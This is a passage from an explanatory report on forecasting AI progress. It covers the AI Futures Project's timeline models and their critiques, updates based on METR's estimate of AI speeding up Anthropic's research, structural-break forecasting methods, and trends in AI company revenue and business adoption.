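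If employees always exaggerate the extra part by the same factor, the exaggeration cancels out of the growth rate. But the first figure is a median from 30 heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the second is a geometric mean, so they are not fully comparable. Small errors in a figure near 1 also change the growth rate a lot. If the first figure had been 1.5, the extra part would have grown only sixfold. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in a February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

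The third anchor is the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. The group ties revenue to capability instead of time so that the forecast responds to changes in the inputs. At 15 points a year, revenue grows tenfold annually. If slower data centre construction reduced progress to 10 points a year, revenue would grow by a factor of 10^(10/15), or about 4.6. The relationship leaves out other influences on revenue, such as how much computing power companies reserve for serving customers.

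The model runs once with each anchor and mixes the results, using weights that each forecaster chooses. All three anchors gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for slightly more confidence. But the same people chose the parameters for all three, and the simulations share paths for compute and labour. Lifland and colleagues say they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results before choosing parameters. Lifland did look at the output of the simple uplift rule before setting his uplift parameters.

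### titotal's critique

The model behind AI 2027 was simpler and more fragile. In 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal examined its equations and code, and objected especially to its faster-than-exponential option, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, n doublings take

10T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

However large n becomes, the total stays below 10T. The horizon therefore becomes infinite after ten times the first doubling time, wherever it starts.

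This makes the forecast depend surprisingly little on what AI can do now. Suppose the first doubling takes 5 months and the target is a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a year of work. AI reaches the target in 31 months from a 4-hour horizon, and in 48 months from a horizon of 15 milliseconds, which is almost a million times shorter. If every doubling took 5 months, the waits would be 45 and 144 months. The early date therefore depended much more on the assumed curve than on the measured horizon. Most readers could not have known this, because the curve was not prominent in the published forecast.

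The forecasters accepted that they should have given the assumption more prominence. In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, they also said that they had never asked anyone to trust the model completely, and that intuition combined with modelling is better than intuition alone. That is a fair defence of modelling, but it doesn't show that this model added information to their intuitions. titotal advised looking for plans that work under extreme uncertainty about AI.

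The critique fits with later changes to the method. The December 2025 model lets users choose exponential or slower growth in the time horizon. The uplift anchor was added partly because it makes the forecast depend less on the shape of the curve.

### Why the dates moved

With median parameters, the 2025 model predicted a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than the automated coder, in 2027 or 2028, while the December model predicted 2032. The group attributed most of the difference to changes in how it modelled the automation of AI research, and less to new data. In particular, it now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated.

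News outlets reported the later dates as a retreat, but AI Futures Project wrote in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that those articles contained substantial errors. The dates then moved earlier again.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
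| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The April revision was based more on data. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) switched to METR's newer task set, added three recently tested models, and shortened its estimates of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo also made a judgement call, lowering his estimate of the 80% time horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

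A plain exponential shows roughly how much each change moved Kokotajlo's date. Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes is 13.7 doublings short of three working years. Shortening each doubling from 5.5 months to 4 brings the date forward by 21 months, and lowering the target to one year brings it forward by another 6. The actual shift was smaller, about a year and a half, because the full model assumes that growth speeds up, which shortens every wait. Part of the drop in doubling time came from METR's change of tasks rather than from faster AI progress.

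The August revision changed the model more than it changed the dates. It also redefined the forecasts to assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. Previously, the forecasters had not agreed on whether to allow for governments or companies slowing AI down. The new definition may account for part of any difference from earlier dates.

The three forecasters used the same equations but still disagreed widely. Halstead's median date for the automated coder was January 2029, between the other two forecasters' medians. Kokotajlo's 80% interval ran from January 2027 to April 2030, while Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

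### The update of 10 November 2026

In its study of Anthropic, published less than three months later, METR estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up and attributed 80% of it to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from these figures that AI alone has raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical rate.

Speeding up all progress by a factor of 1.7 requires making staff far more than 1.7 times as productive. In the equation at the start of this section, growth must rise from 15 to 25.5 points, so software research must go 2.05 times as fast. Suppose research output depends equally on labour and experimental compute, so that multiplying labour by 4 only doubles output. AI would then have to make labour 4.2 times as productive. Making labour 1.7 times as productive would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.2.

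Such an acceleration was very unlikely under the August forecasts. Even Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive of the three, put the probability of an acceleration of 1.7 or more by November 2026 below 4%.

Lifland and colleagues put together several simple extrapolations and a filtered version of their simulation instead of relying on the existing forecasts. Most of the methods now forecast the superhuman AI researcher instead of the automated coder.

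| Method | Date of superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only paths with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Research taste, at the recent pace of progress | July or September 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 |
| AI's effect on software research per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's data on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
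| Labour uplift reported by staff | Mid-2028 |

The research-taste method gives July or September, depending on whether it allows for uncertainty in its parameters. It assumes that progress continues at its recent pace. The extrapolations of task automation and labour uplift also leave out further acceleration from AI, so their dates would be too late if the feedback strengthened. On the other hand, Lifland and colleagues warn that employees may overstate their uplift.

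AI's effect on software research must have grown by a larger factor with each recent ECI point, and the fourth method extends that pattern. It gives December 2027 if the staff's reports of uplift are accurate, and July if nearly all of the speed-up has happened in the past year.

In a software-only singularity, AI improves its own software so fast that each doubling of ability takes less time than the last, even without more computing power. If this occurs, Davidson's toy model predicts superintelligence within about a year. Lifland and colleagues place an earlier step, the superhuman AI researcher, in 2027.

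The condition does most of the work. Suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling of research effort eventually produces r doublings of software efficiency. In a standard growth equation, the time per doubling then changes by a factor of

2^(1/r − 1)

after each doubling. If r is 1.5, each doubling takes 79% as long as the last, so if the first takes 3 months, the whole series fits into 15 months. If r is 1.2, it takes 28 months. If r is below 1, every doubling takes longer than the one before and there is no singularity. Real systems would hit limits before the series ended, but small changes in r clearly make a great difference.

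After considering all this, every member of the group expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They gave probabilities of 35% to 65% that TED-AI would arrive before 2028. Lifland's median for the superhuman AI researcher had been about 2030.

All these forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, and that assumption could easily fail. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's chief executive called for a voluntary global slowdown, with support from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI but not from Nvidia's chief executive or President Trump. If companies slow down and no such AI appears in 2027, its absence will be little evidence of whether the forecast was right. A forecaster who wants the most likely calendar date has to account separately for the probability and length of a slowdown.

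### Filtering on an outcome the model thought unlikely

Filtering is a form of Bayesian updating. The computer simulates many paths, discards those that conflict with the new observation, and uses the rest as the new forecast. If the model is right and the observation is accurate, this is the correct way to update. Unlike adjusting the median by hand, it also keeps the parameters consistent with one another.

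But an outcome with a probability below 4% is also evidence against the model. Suppose a forecaster initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the model's structure is wrong, and that a better model would have given the acceleration a probability of 30%. Taking 4% for the existing model, the chance that its structure is wrong rises to

(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.04) = 45%

Filtering leaves this doubt out because it considers only explanations from the model's own paths. Fewer than 400 of every 10,000 simulations reach 1.7. Running more simulations makes the median of the surviving paths more precise, but not more accurate. The surviving paths combine parameter values that the forecasters considered unlikely, in a region where they had little reason to check the model closely.

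Treating 1.7 as exact is also a problem because METR's wider range for the total acceleration, 1.3 to 3, corresponds to about 1.24 to 2.6 if AI accounts for 80% of the speedup above 1. According to Mowshowitz, the blogger Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. A forecaster might start with a median of 1.25 and a 4% chance of 1.7 or more. If the forecaster assumes normal distributions on the log scale and reads METR's range as a 90% interval, the best combined estimate is about 1.4. A starting distribution with a fatter tail would give a higher estimate, so the result depends on the tail, which is the part of the distribution the forecaster knows least about.

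A forecaster can allow for measurement error by weighting the paths instead of discarding them. Each path that reaches an acceleration of a gets a weight of

exp[−(ln a − ln 1.7)² / 2σ²]

where σ is the uncertainty of the measurement on the log scale. With the σ of 0.225 implied by that interval, a path that reaches 1.4 keeps 69% of the maximum weight, and one that reaches 1.25 keeps 39%. The resulting date would probably be later than February 2027.

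When Lifland and colleagues also required an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026, the filtered model gave later dates. Many of the paths that reached 1.7 in November had climbed faster than from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months, which brought their later milestones forward. The February date therefore depends on how fast the acceleration rose as well as on its level in November. It is also one of the quickest forecasts to check, because it falls only three months after publication.

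### One company's data behind most of the dates

The spread from February 2027 to mid-2028 is not a probability interval. The filtered model and the research-taste extrapolation both depend on METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace. The automation levels come from Anthropic's own data, and the labour uplift comes from self-reports. If six forecasts have errors with a correlation of 0.8, together they provide only as much information as 1.2 independent forecasts.

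Anthropic's redactions also prevent outsiders from checking most of the reasoning behind the 80%. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR considered other explanations. A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR did not think they could explain why it lasted.

If AI accounted for half of the 1.9-fold acceleration instead of 80%, its contribution would be 1.45. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a total acceleration of 1.4 for an analysis that includes other companies' models. With that total, an 80% share would put AI's contribution at 1.32. Neither contribution is far above what some forecasters already expected, so much of the surprise depends on which analysis is right.

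In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz objects to how much the forecasts moved. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and asks whether forecasters should be so sensitive to the exact points on one graph. He also thinks much of the evidence was available earlier. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in a document about Claude Opus 5.5. On this view, the group updated late and then relied too much on one source.

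Evidence from outside Anthropic would help more than another calculation based on the same report. The OpenAI and Google data that Naam analysed point towards slower growth. Those data cover real research tasks, while METR's estimate of the acceleration applies to well-specified tasks. A superhuman AI researcher would also have to choose good research directions. An ensemble that included Naam's data would have a longer tail of late dates.

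### Explaining the miss

Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the matter urgent. They admit that their modelling may contain errors but think these are very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. To understand why the August model failed, they examined changes to its parameters and structure. They called this analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. One of their leading candidate explanations concerns coding by AI systems already close to the automated-coder level.

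The December 2025 revision may also have made one part of the forecast worse, even though it looked like an improvement in modelling. It moved the forecasts several years later, partly by assuming a smaller speed-up from AI before AI can automate all coding. METR's estimate contradicts that assumption more directly than the assumptions about the growth of compute or the difficulty of finding new ideas, but it is too uncertain to confirm that the change was a mistake.

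The reason for the miss affects the next forecast. The filtered model predicts a superhuman AI researcher so early partly because, in its typical path, AI already matched a median human researcher's taste in September 2026. Under the forecasters' parameters, a top researcher's taste is worth roughly four times as much as a median researcher's, so little further improvement would be needed. If faster coding explains the acceleration instead, AI's taste may be much weaker, and the wait from an automated coder to a superhuman AI researcher would be longer.

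Direct tests of taste give mixed results. Halstead cites preliminary work by P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans, but only on tasks with verifiable answers. In METR's November tests, staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The first result supports the filtered model's explanation, and the second suggests that AI still lacks the judgement for more open-ended research.

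## Allowing for breaks that have not happened yet

A causal model can predict a break only if its equations include the cause, and most curves fitted to past data cannot predict one. A forecaster can still allow for future breaks by estimating how often they happen and how much they change the growth rate.

### Why an interval from one trend is too narrow

The interval around a fitted trend usually covers the noise in a single observation and the error in the estimated growth rate. It leaves out any change in the true growth rate after the forecast date. Suppose breaks occur at random λ times a year on average, and each changes the growth rate by a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation τ. The variance of a forecast h years ahead is then

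σ² + vh² + λτ²h³/3

where σ² is the variance of the noise and v is the variance of the estimated growth rate. The last term grows fastest because a longer forecast leaves time for more breaks and gives each one longer to act.

Suppose the noise is 0.6 doublings, the error in the growth rate is 0.36 doublings a year, one break occurs every three years, and τ is 2 doublings a year. Future breaks then contribute only 2% of the forecast variance three months ahead, so a forecaster can safely ignore them over that period, but they contribute 48% after one year and 80% after two.

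### Drawing the next regime from past ones

Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2006), in *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*, build future breaks into the forecast. Their method works in four steps:

1. Find the past breaks and fit a model to each regime.
2. Estimate how much the regimes differ and how long they tend to last.
3. Simulate the future, drawing the date of any new break from the estimated chance of one each month. After a break, draw new parameters from the distribution that describes the past regimes.
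4. Repeat many times and use the results as the predictive distribution.

In their 2004 working paper, Pesaran and colleagues tested the method on the interest rate of three-month US Treasury bills. They found six breaks between 1947 and 1997, then forecast the 60 months after December 1997. Allowing for new breaks reduced the RMSE from 1.58 to 1.37 percentage points. A model fitted to the full history had an RMSE of 2.06, and one fitted to the latest five years had an RMSE of 2.00.

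The rate fell sharply after 2000, probably because of another break. The table, calculated from the percentages in the paper, shows how many outcomes fell outside the 90% intervals.

| Period | Assuming no new break | Allowing for new breaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1998–2000 | 5 of 36 months | 11 of 36 months |
| 2001–2002 | 16 of 24 months | 0 of 24 months |

Allowing for breaks helped a lot once the rate fell but worsened coverage before then, possibly because it shifts the centre of the forecast as well as widening it. All 60 forecasts concern one series and start from the same month, so they amount to a single test.

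Bauwens, Koop and colleagues (2011), in *The Contribution of Structural Break Models to Forecasting Macroeconomic Series*, compared this and other methods on 60 American economic series. For 85% of the quarterly series, the best model with breaks had a lower RMSE one quarter ahead than the best model without them, though usually by less than 5%. But when they scored the whole predictive distribution, models without breaks, many of them fitted to a short recent window, did better on about 80% of the quarterly series and at least 95% of the monthly ones. The average differences were not statistically significant, but they suggest that models with breaks often produce distributions of the wrong width, probably too wide.

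The methods also differ in what they assume follows a break. Pesaran and colleagues draw the new regime from all past ones, while Gary Koop and Simon Potter centre it on the latest. METR's time horizon grew by roughly two doublings a year over the long run and four a year since 2024. If these are treated as two regimes, the first method would forecast about three doublings a year after the next break, a slowdown, and the second would forecast four. Bauwens and colleagues note that the choice matters less when past breaks are few, because the estimated spread between regimes is then large. With so few regimes, the forecast depends heavily on the prior, and Maheu and Gordon (2008), in *Learning, forecasting and structural breaks*, stress that the prior should match what the forecaster considers a plausible forecast.

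### How likely is a break in the next year?

A simpler calculation needs only a count of past breaks. Suppose breaks occur at a constant but unknown rate λ, and k of them occurred in the past T years. The forecaster starts with a Jeffreys prior, a standard way to express very little prior knowledge, which makes the probability density of λ proportional to 1/√λ. Updating on the count gives a gamma distribution with shape k + ½ and rate T. Averaging over it, the chance of at least one break in the next s years is

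1 − [T / (T + s)]^(k + ½)

| Breaks in the past five years | Chance of a break within one year | Within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 15% |
| 1 | 24% | 40% |
| 2 | 37% | 57% |
| 3 | 47% | 69% |

Lindy's Law has the same form, with an exponent of 1 and T measured from the last change.

Forecasters disagree about which row applies to AI. Counting the acceleration of 2024 and the one that METR dates to October 2025 gives two breaks, although the evidence for the later one comes from a single company's data. Including the pause after GPT-4 could bring the count to three. The estimate also depends on the starting date. Two breaks since the beginning of 2019 would give a chance of about 26% of another break in the next year.

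Tests on short series can miss real breaks or detect false ones, so a forecaster can average over the possible numbers of breaks in the series. Assigning a probability of 10% to no breaks, 40% to one, 40% to two and 10% to three gives a 30% chance of a break in the next year.

### A forecast with three possible regimes

Suppose the time horizon is now 40 hours, the unconfirmed figure for GPT-6 Astra, and doubles every four months. If this trend holds, the horizon will reach 320 hours in a year. Assume also that, without a break, the forecast's errors have a standard deviation of 0.7 doublings.

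The forecast now includes a 15% chance that the growth rate doubles at some point during the year and a 15% chance that it halves. At most one break occurs, and it is equally likely to fall on any date. The table shows the resulting time horizons in hours.

| Scenario | Probability | 5% quantile | Median | 95% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 70% | 144 | 320 | 711 |
| Faster growth | 15% | 257 | 905 | 3,180 |
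| Slower growth | 15% | 74 | 190 | 486 |
| All three combined | 100% | 122 | 326 | 1,330 |

Allowing for future breaks raises the median by 2% and almost doubles the top of the 90% interval. The chance of exceeding 1,000 hours rises from 0.9% to 7.5%, and the chance of staying below 100 hours rises from 0.8% to 2.6%. If these assumptions are right, the 90% interval from the single trend contains the outcome only 79% of the time.

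The upper tail widens more because doubling the growth rate adds as many as three doublings over the year, while halving it removes at most 1.5. The median does not change because the two kinds of break are equally likely. If every break were an acceleration, the median would rise to about 390 hours and the 95% quantile to about 2,000.

### What could cause the next break

AI's growing role in research is the best-documented reason to expect faster growth. METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent speed-up to it. People still direct the research, but The Indian Express quotes METR as seeing "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarizes METR's findings as showing that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions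 to model training on its own, but that development could by default accelerate further.

A new training method could also raise the growth rate, as reasoning models may have done in 2024. A method that extended reinforcement learning to work requiring judgement might speed up progress on open-ended tasks without changing the trend on checkable tasks. A forecaster therefore needs to estimate the probability of a break separately for each series.

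A shortage of chips, or of electricity to run them, could limit computing power and slow growth. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the price of computing power rose by 30% in four months in early 2026, after historically falling by about 30% a year. This evidence is ambiguous because higher prices make experiments more expensive, but Todd also expects prices to rise if AI work becomes more valuable. He therefore treats higher prices as a possible sign of acceleration.

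Money and data could run short too. Soon after GPT-5's release in 2025, METR wrote that the rate of progress already required a potentially unsustainable pace of investment. Anthropic has since gone public in what Newsroom America calls a blockbuster flotation, which makes a shortage of money less likely in the near term, at least for that company. METR tentatively saw no major obstacle from data over the following year.

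Companies or governments might deliberately slow progress. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown on 12 September 2026, but two months later OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The launch shows that releases continued, but it is weak evidence about the pace of training.

A temporary pause would cause a level shift and leave the slope unchanged. If progress stopped for three months and then resumed at the old rate, the horizon in the example would reach 190 hours after a year instead of 320, and it would stay three months behind the original trend. A lasting agreement to train models more slowly would lower the slope, so the gap would keep widening.

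### When to use a probability for a named cause

The historical break rate is a sensible starting point for a forecaster who knows only that trends sometimes change. If the forecaster has evidence about a specific cause and can estimate its effect on growth, they should use the probability of that cause instead. Pesaran and colleagues similarly suggest that the chance of a break in an economic series could depend on indicators such as the likelihood of an oil price shock.

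The forecaster must avoid counting the same cause twice. Suppose AI-driven research caused one of two breaks in the past five years. Removing that break from the count leaves a 24% chance of a break from other causes. If the forecaster gives further AI-driven acceleration a 20% chance and treats the two as independent, the total is

1 − (0.76 × 0.80) = 39%

This is close to the 37% from counting both breaks, but the forecaster now knows that about half of the risk is of faster growth. None of the counted breaks came from a deliberate slowdown, so the forecaster should add the probability of one without removing anything from the count.

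Evidence about a cause can also change what a forecaster expects after a surprising result. Todd considered four explanations for Claude Mythos Preview's high scores:

- A fluke would mean no break.
- An unusually large increase in training compute would be a level shift, because the company could not keep repeating it.
- General skills that help with tasks of any length could make growth accelerate lastingly.
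- More productive researchers could do the same.

Todd found the first two most plausible, partly because he estimated that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of only about 1.2. METR's November findings make the explanation based on researchers' productivity look more plausible than he thought. Even well-reasoned probabilities for causes can therefore need large revisions within months.

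Forecasters can prepare for such revisions by stating in advance what evidence would change their minds. In a 2025 pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters (people with excellent records on other questions) how likely it was that before 2029 effective compute would grow as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018, a threefold acceleration. The experts' median probability was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When they assumed that AI outperformed people on month-long open-ended research projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%.

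Most of the disagreement was therefore about whether AI would reach that level, which later tests can check. But the sample was tiny, and METR warns that some participants may have interpreted the question differently.

### Guesses and hidden zeros

One objection is that these probabilities are guesses. Nobody can estimate the chance of an international slowdown from past cases, and even the historical rate depends on a disputed count. An interval that looks precise may therefore reflect only the forecaster's opinion.

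Leaving breaks out of a forecast amounts to giving them a probability of zero, which is a much worse guess than a rough estimate. The logarithmic score penalises a forecaster by the negative log of the probability given to what happened. If the true chance of a break is 30%, a forecast of 15% raises the average penalty by 0.07 points compared with a forecast of 30%, a forecast of 50% raises it by 0.08, and a forecast of 1% raises it by 0.78. With a forecast of zero, the penalty is infinite as soon as a break occurs.

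This reply justifies including breaks, but not assigning them any particular probability. The results of Bauwens and colleagues are a reason not to make intervals as wide as possible just to be safe. A forecaster who distrusts single probabilities can report a range instead. *Robust Forecasting* (2020) develops this approach for breaks that occur just as the forecast begins. It lets the distribution of future shocks differ from the past one within a chosen neighbourhood of alternatives. The forecaster doesn't have to assign each alternative a probability, but must still choose the neighbourhood's size.

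A simpler safeguard is to publish the break probability alongside the forecast, so that readers can substitute their own. In the three-regime example, lowering the total chance of a break from 30% to 15% reduces the 95% quantile from 1,330 hours to about 920, while raising it to 50% increases the quantile to about 1,800. The median stays between 323 and 333 hours in all three cases. People who disagree about future breaks may therefore publish almost the same central forecast but differ several-fold on the chance of an extreme outcome.

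## Forecasting revenue, users and business adoption

Some breaks in revenue, user and adoption series come from how analysts add up or measure the data, and others from a company's decision to hold back a finished model.

### A total can accelerate when none of its parts does

A company's run rate is its latest monthly or quarterly revenue scaled up to a year. Suppose OpenAI starts with a run rate of $20 billion and Anthropic with one of $9 billion, roughly their levels at the end of 2025. Todd estimated in spring 2026 that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As an illustration rather than a forecast, the table keeps these rates fixed at 3.5 and 10 and shows the resulting run rates in billions of dollars.

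| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Total | Growth of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 9 | 29 | |
| After 1 year | 70 | 90 | 160 | 5.5× |
| After 2 years | 245 | 900 | 1,145 | 7.2× |

The total accelerates because its growth is an average of the two companies' growth, weighted by their shares at the start of the year. Anthropic's share rises from 31% to 56% after one year, so its faster growth counts for more. If s is Anthropic's share and g₁ and g₂ are the two continuous growth rates, the growth rate of the total increases at a speed of

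s(1 − s)(g₂ − g₁)²

If each part of a total grows at a constant rate, the total always bends upwards on a log scale unless all the rates are the same. A test for a slope change may well find one even though no part's growth rate has changed.

Todd's figures show this pattern. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. The changing mix cannot explain all of the last increase, because with the fixed rates in the table, annualised growth in the first quarter of 2026 would have been about 5-fold. Anthropic's growth had sped up to an annualised 81-fold, which Todd thought it could not sustain because there was too little computing power.

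Lifland and colleagues follow only the leading company when they use revenue as an anchor for the AI Futures Model. This avoids the gradual bend in the trend but can create a sharp one. In the illustration, Anthropic overtakes OpenAI after nine months, and the leader's growth rate jumps from 3.5 to 10 even though neither company's own growth rate has changed.

### What the latest run rates show

| Company and date in 2026 | Run rate | Origin of the figure |
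|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 30 September | $71 billion | Company filing |
| Anthropic, 31 October | $81 billion | Company filing |
| OpenAI, September | $50 billion | Unnamed source, with a similar figure from the finance chief |
| OpenAI, end of November | $50 billion | Unnamed sources |

NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* reports Anthropic's figures, which are the firmer ones. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) attributes the later figure to a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

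The Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (Hindustan Times, 2026) attributes OpenAI's November figure to people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not immediately verify it, according to The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*. The September figure has better support because OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, gave a similar one in an interview. It conflicts with an earlier report by Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, whose unnamed sources had put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion. A forecast based on that number would have begun about 40% too high.

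Ten months of growth at the illustration's rates would have brought OpenAI to $57 billion and Anthropic to $61 billion by the end of October. If OpenAI was actually at $50 billion, the two companies' total was $131 billion, only 11% above the illustration. But OpenAI was 12% below its path and Anthropic 32% above, so the total looks accurate mainly because the errors partly cancelled.

Growth had also slowed by then. Anthropic's run rate rose by 14% in October, a pace that would multiply it by 4.9 over a year, while OpenAI's apparently did not rise. Their combined run rate rose by 8%, which would multiply it by 2.6 over a year. Anthropic's increasing share still pushed combined growth up, but slower growth at both companies outweighed that effect. A single month is weak evidence of a lasting change.

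Quarterly revenue is less sensitive to one good or bad month. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) gives Anthropic revenue of $11.56 billion in the second quarter and $16.96 billion in the third, up 47%. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports similar growth for OpenAI, citing one unnamed source. Because the two companies grew at almost the same rate, the composition effect had nearly vanished. Their combined revenue is only approximate because, according to the same article, they have historically calculated revenue differently.

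Comparisons with the previous year can hide such a slowdown for months. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) lists annual revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, close to tenfold growth each year. Revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about 13 times that of the same period in 2025, but the latest quarter's growth rate, if it continued, would increase revenue only 4.6-fold in a year. The year-on-year figure is higher because it still includes the spring, when revenue rose 2.4-fold in one quarter.

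### From a run rate to a year's revenue

OpenAI's annualised figure combines revenue from active subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent usage. A burst of usage after a product launch therefore enters the figure as if it would last all year. OpenAI's sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September, so the flat period that followed may partly reflect the end of such a burst.

If a run rate starts the year at R and grows continuously at rate g, the revenue booked over that year is

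R(e^g − 1) / g

CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) cites a report, again from unnamed sources, that OpenAI expects revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027. If the run rate is still $50 billion at the start of 2027, then by the formula it would have to grow 3.8-fold, to about $190 billion, to produce that revenue. Tripling the run rate would bring in only about $91 billion. The run rate grew about 2.5-fold in the first eleven months of 2026, so OpenAI's plan depends on it growing faster in 2027. The November figure was nearly 20% below OpenAI's latest short-range forecast, its internal outlook for the quarter.

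### When the survey question changes

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of firms whether they use AI. In late 2025 it broadened the question from using AI to produce goods or services to using it in any business function. About 10% of firms answered yes to the old question, and about 18% to the new one in November 2025. The jump comes from the change in the question and is almost no evidence of how many firms adopted AI that month.

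*Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share had reached about 22% on the new question by the summer of 2026. Measured with a consistent question, adoption rose by about a fifth in about eight months. Combining the raw numbers from the old and new questions would make it appear to have more than doubled, from 10% to 22%.

To use both stretches of data, a forecaster can fit one trend with a step at the date of the change:

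log[y / (1 − y)] = a + bt + δD

Here y is the share of firms that use AI, b is the growth rate, and D is 0 for the old question and 1 for the new one. The step δ accounts for the change in wording. Because the forecaster knows when the wording changed, the step adds only one parameter and requires no search for a break.

The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which keeps every converted value between 0% and 100%. Going from 10% to 18% multiplies the odds by 1.98. The table compares this conversion from the old question to the new one with two simpler conversions.

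| Old question | Add 8 points | Multiply share by 1.8 | Multiply odds by 1.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | 9% | 9.4% |
| 10% | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| 50% | 58% | 90% | 66% |

Adding 8 points to each value more than doubles the early ones and makes past growth look too slow. The other two methods give similar values at low adoption but diverge later, and multiplying the share eventually gives values above 100%.

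Each conversion still assumes that the two questions would have shown the same growth. They may not have, because the broader question also counts firms that use a chatbot only for letters or marketing, and such firms may adopt earlier. If the Bureau had asked a random half of its sample the old question and the other half the new one for a year, forecasters could have compared growth rates as well as levels.

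### The Bass model and its ceiling

Marketing researchers have long used a model that Frank Bass published in 1969 to forecast how a new product spreads:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted, and m is the ceiling, so the number of adopters is mF. Those who have not yet adopted do so at a rate of p + qF, where p is adoption on their own initiative and qF is adoption through contact with existing users. New adoptions peak when F reaches ½ − p/(2q). In 1990, Sultan, Farley and Lehmann reported averages of p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 a year across past applications. With those values, the peak comes after about six years, at 46% of the ceiling.

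The model's weak point is its estimate of the ceiling, m. Christophe Van den Bulte and Gary Lilien showed in 1997 that models of this kind often place the ceiling close to the number of adopters in the latest data. As later observations are added, the estimated ceiling tends to rise and q tends to fall. They attributed this to data that contain too little information for the number of parameters. The same problem makes ceilings in capability curves hard to see.

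The Census series is too short to single out one curve. If p is zero, the Bass model becomes a sigmoid. The table shows three sigmoids that all pass exactly through 18% in November 2025 and 22% eight months later.

| Ceiling | q per year | March 2027 | November 2027 | November 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of firms | 0.91 | 25.0% | 27.1% | 29.8% |
| 50% of firms | 0.50 | 26.2% | 30.3% | 44% |
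| 100% of firms | 0.38 | 26.6% | 31.8% | 59% |

Suppose the true ceiling is 100% and the Bureau measures adoption in March 2027 as 25.6% instead of 26.6%. The sigmoid through all three points then has a ceiling of 36%. If the Bureau instead measures 27.6%, no finite ceiling fits. A forecaster would probably reject the second result as absurd but might well publish the first, which adds to the bias towards low ceilings.

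Outside evidence can replace the missing information. A forecaster might set the ceiling by counting the firms whose work AI could plausibly help, or take q from similar products. Those products must closely match the one being forecast, because raising q from 0.38 to 0.50 in the table halves the estimated ceiling.

User counts fit the Bass model less well than first adoptions do, because weekly users can leave, whereas adopters in the model never do. The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday* reports that OpenAI had more than one billion weekly users and 2.5 million business customers in September 2026. The user figure is also only a lower bound.

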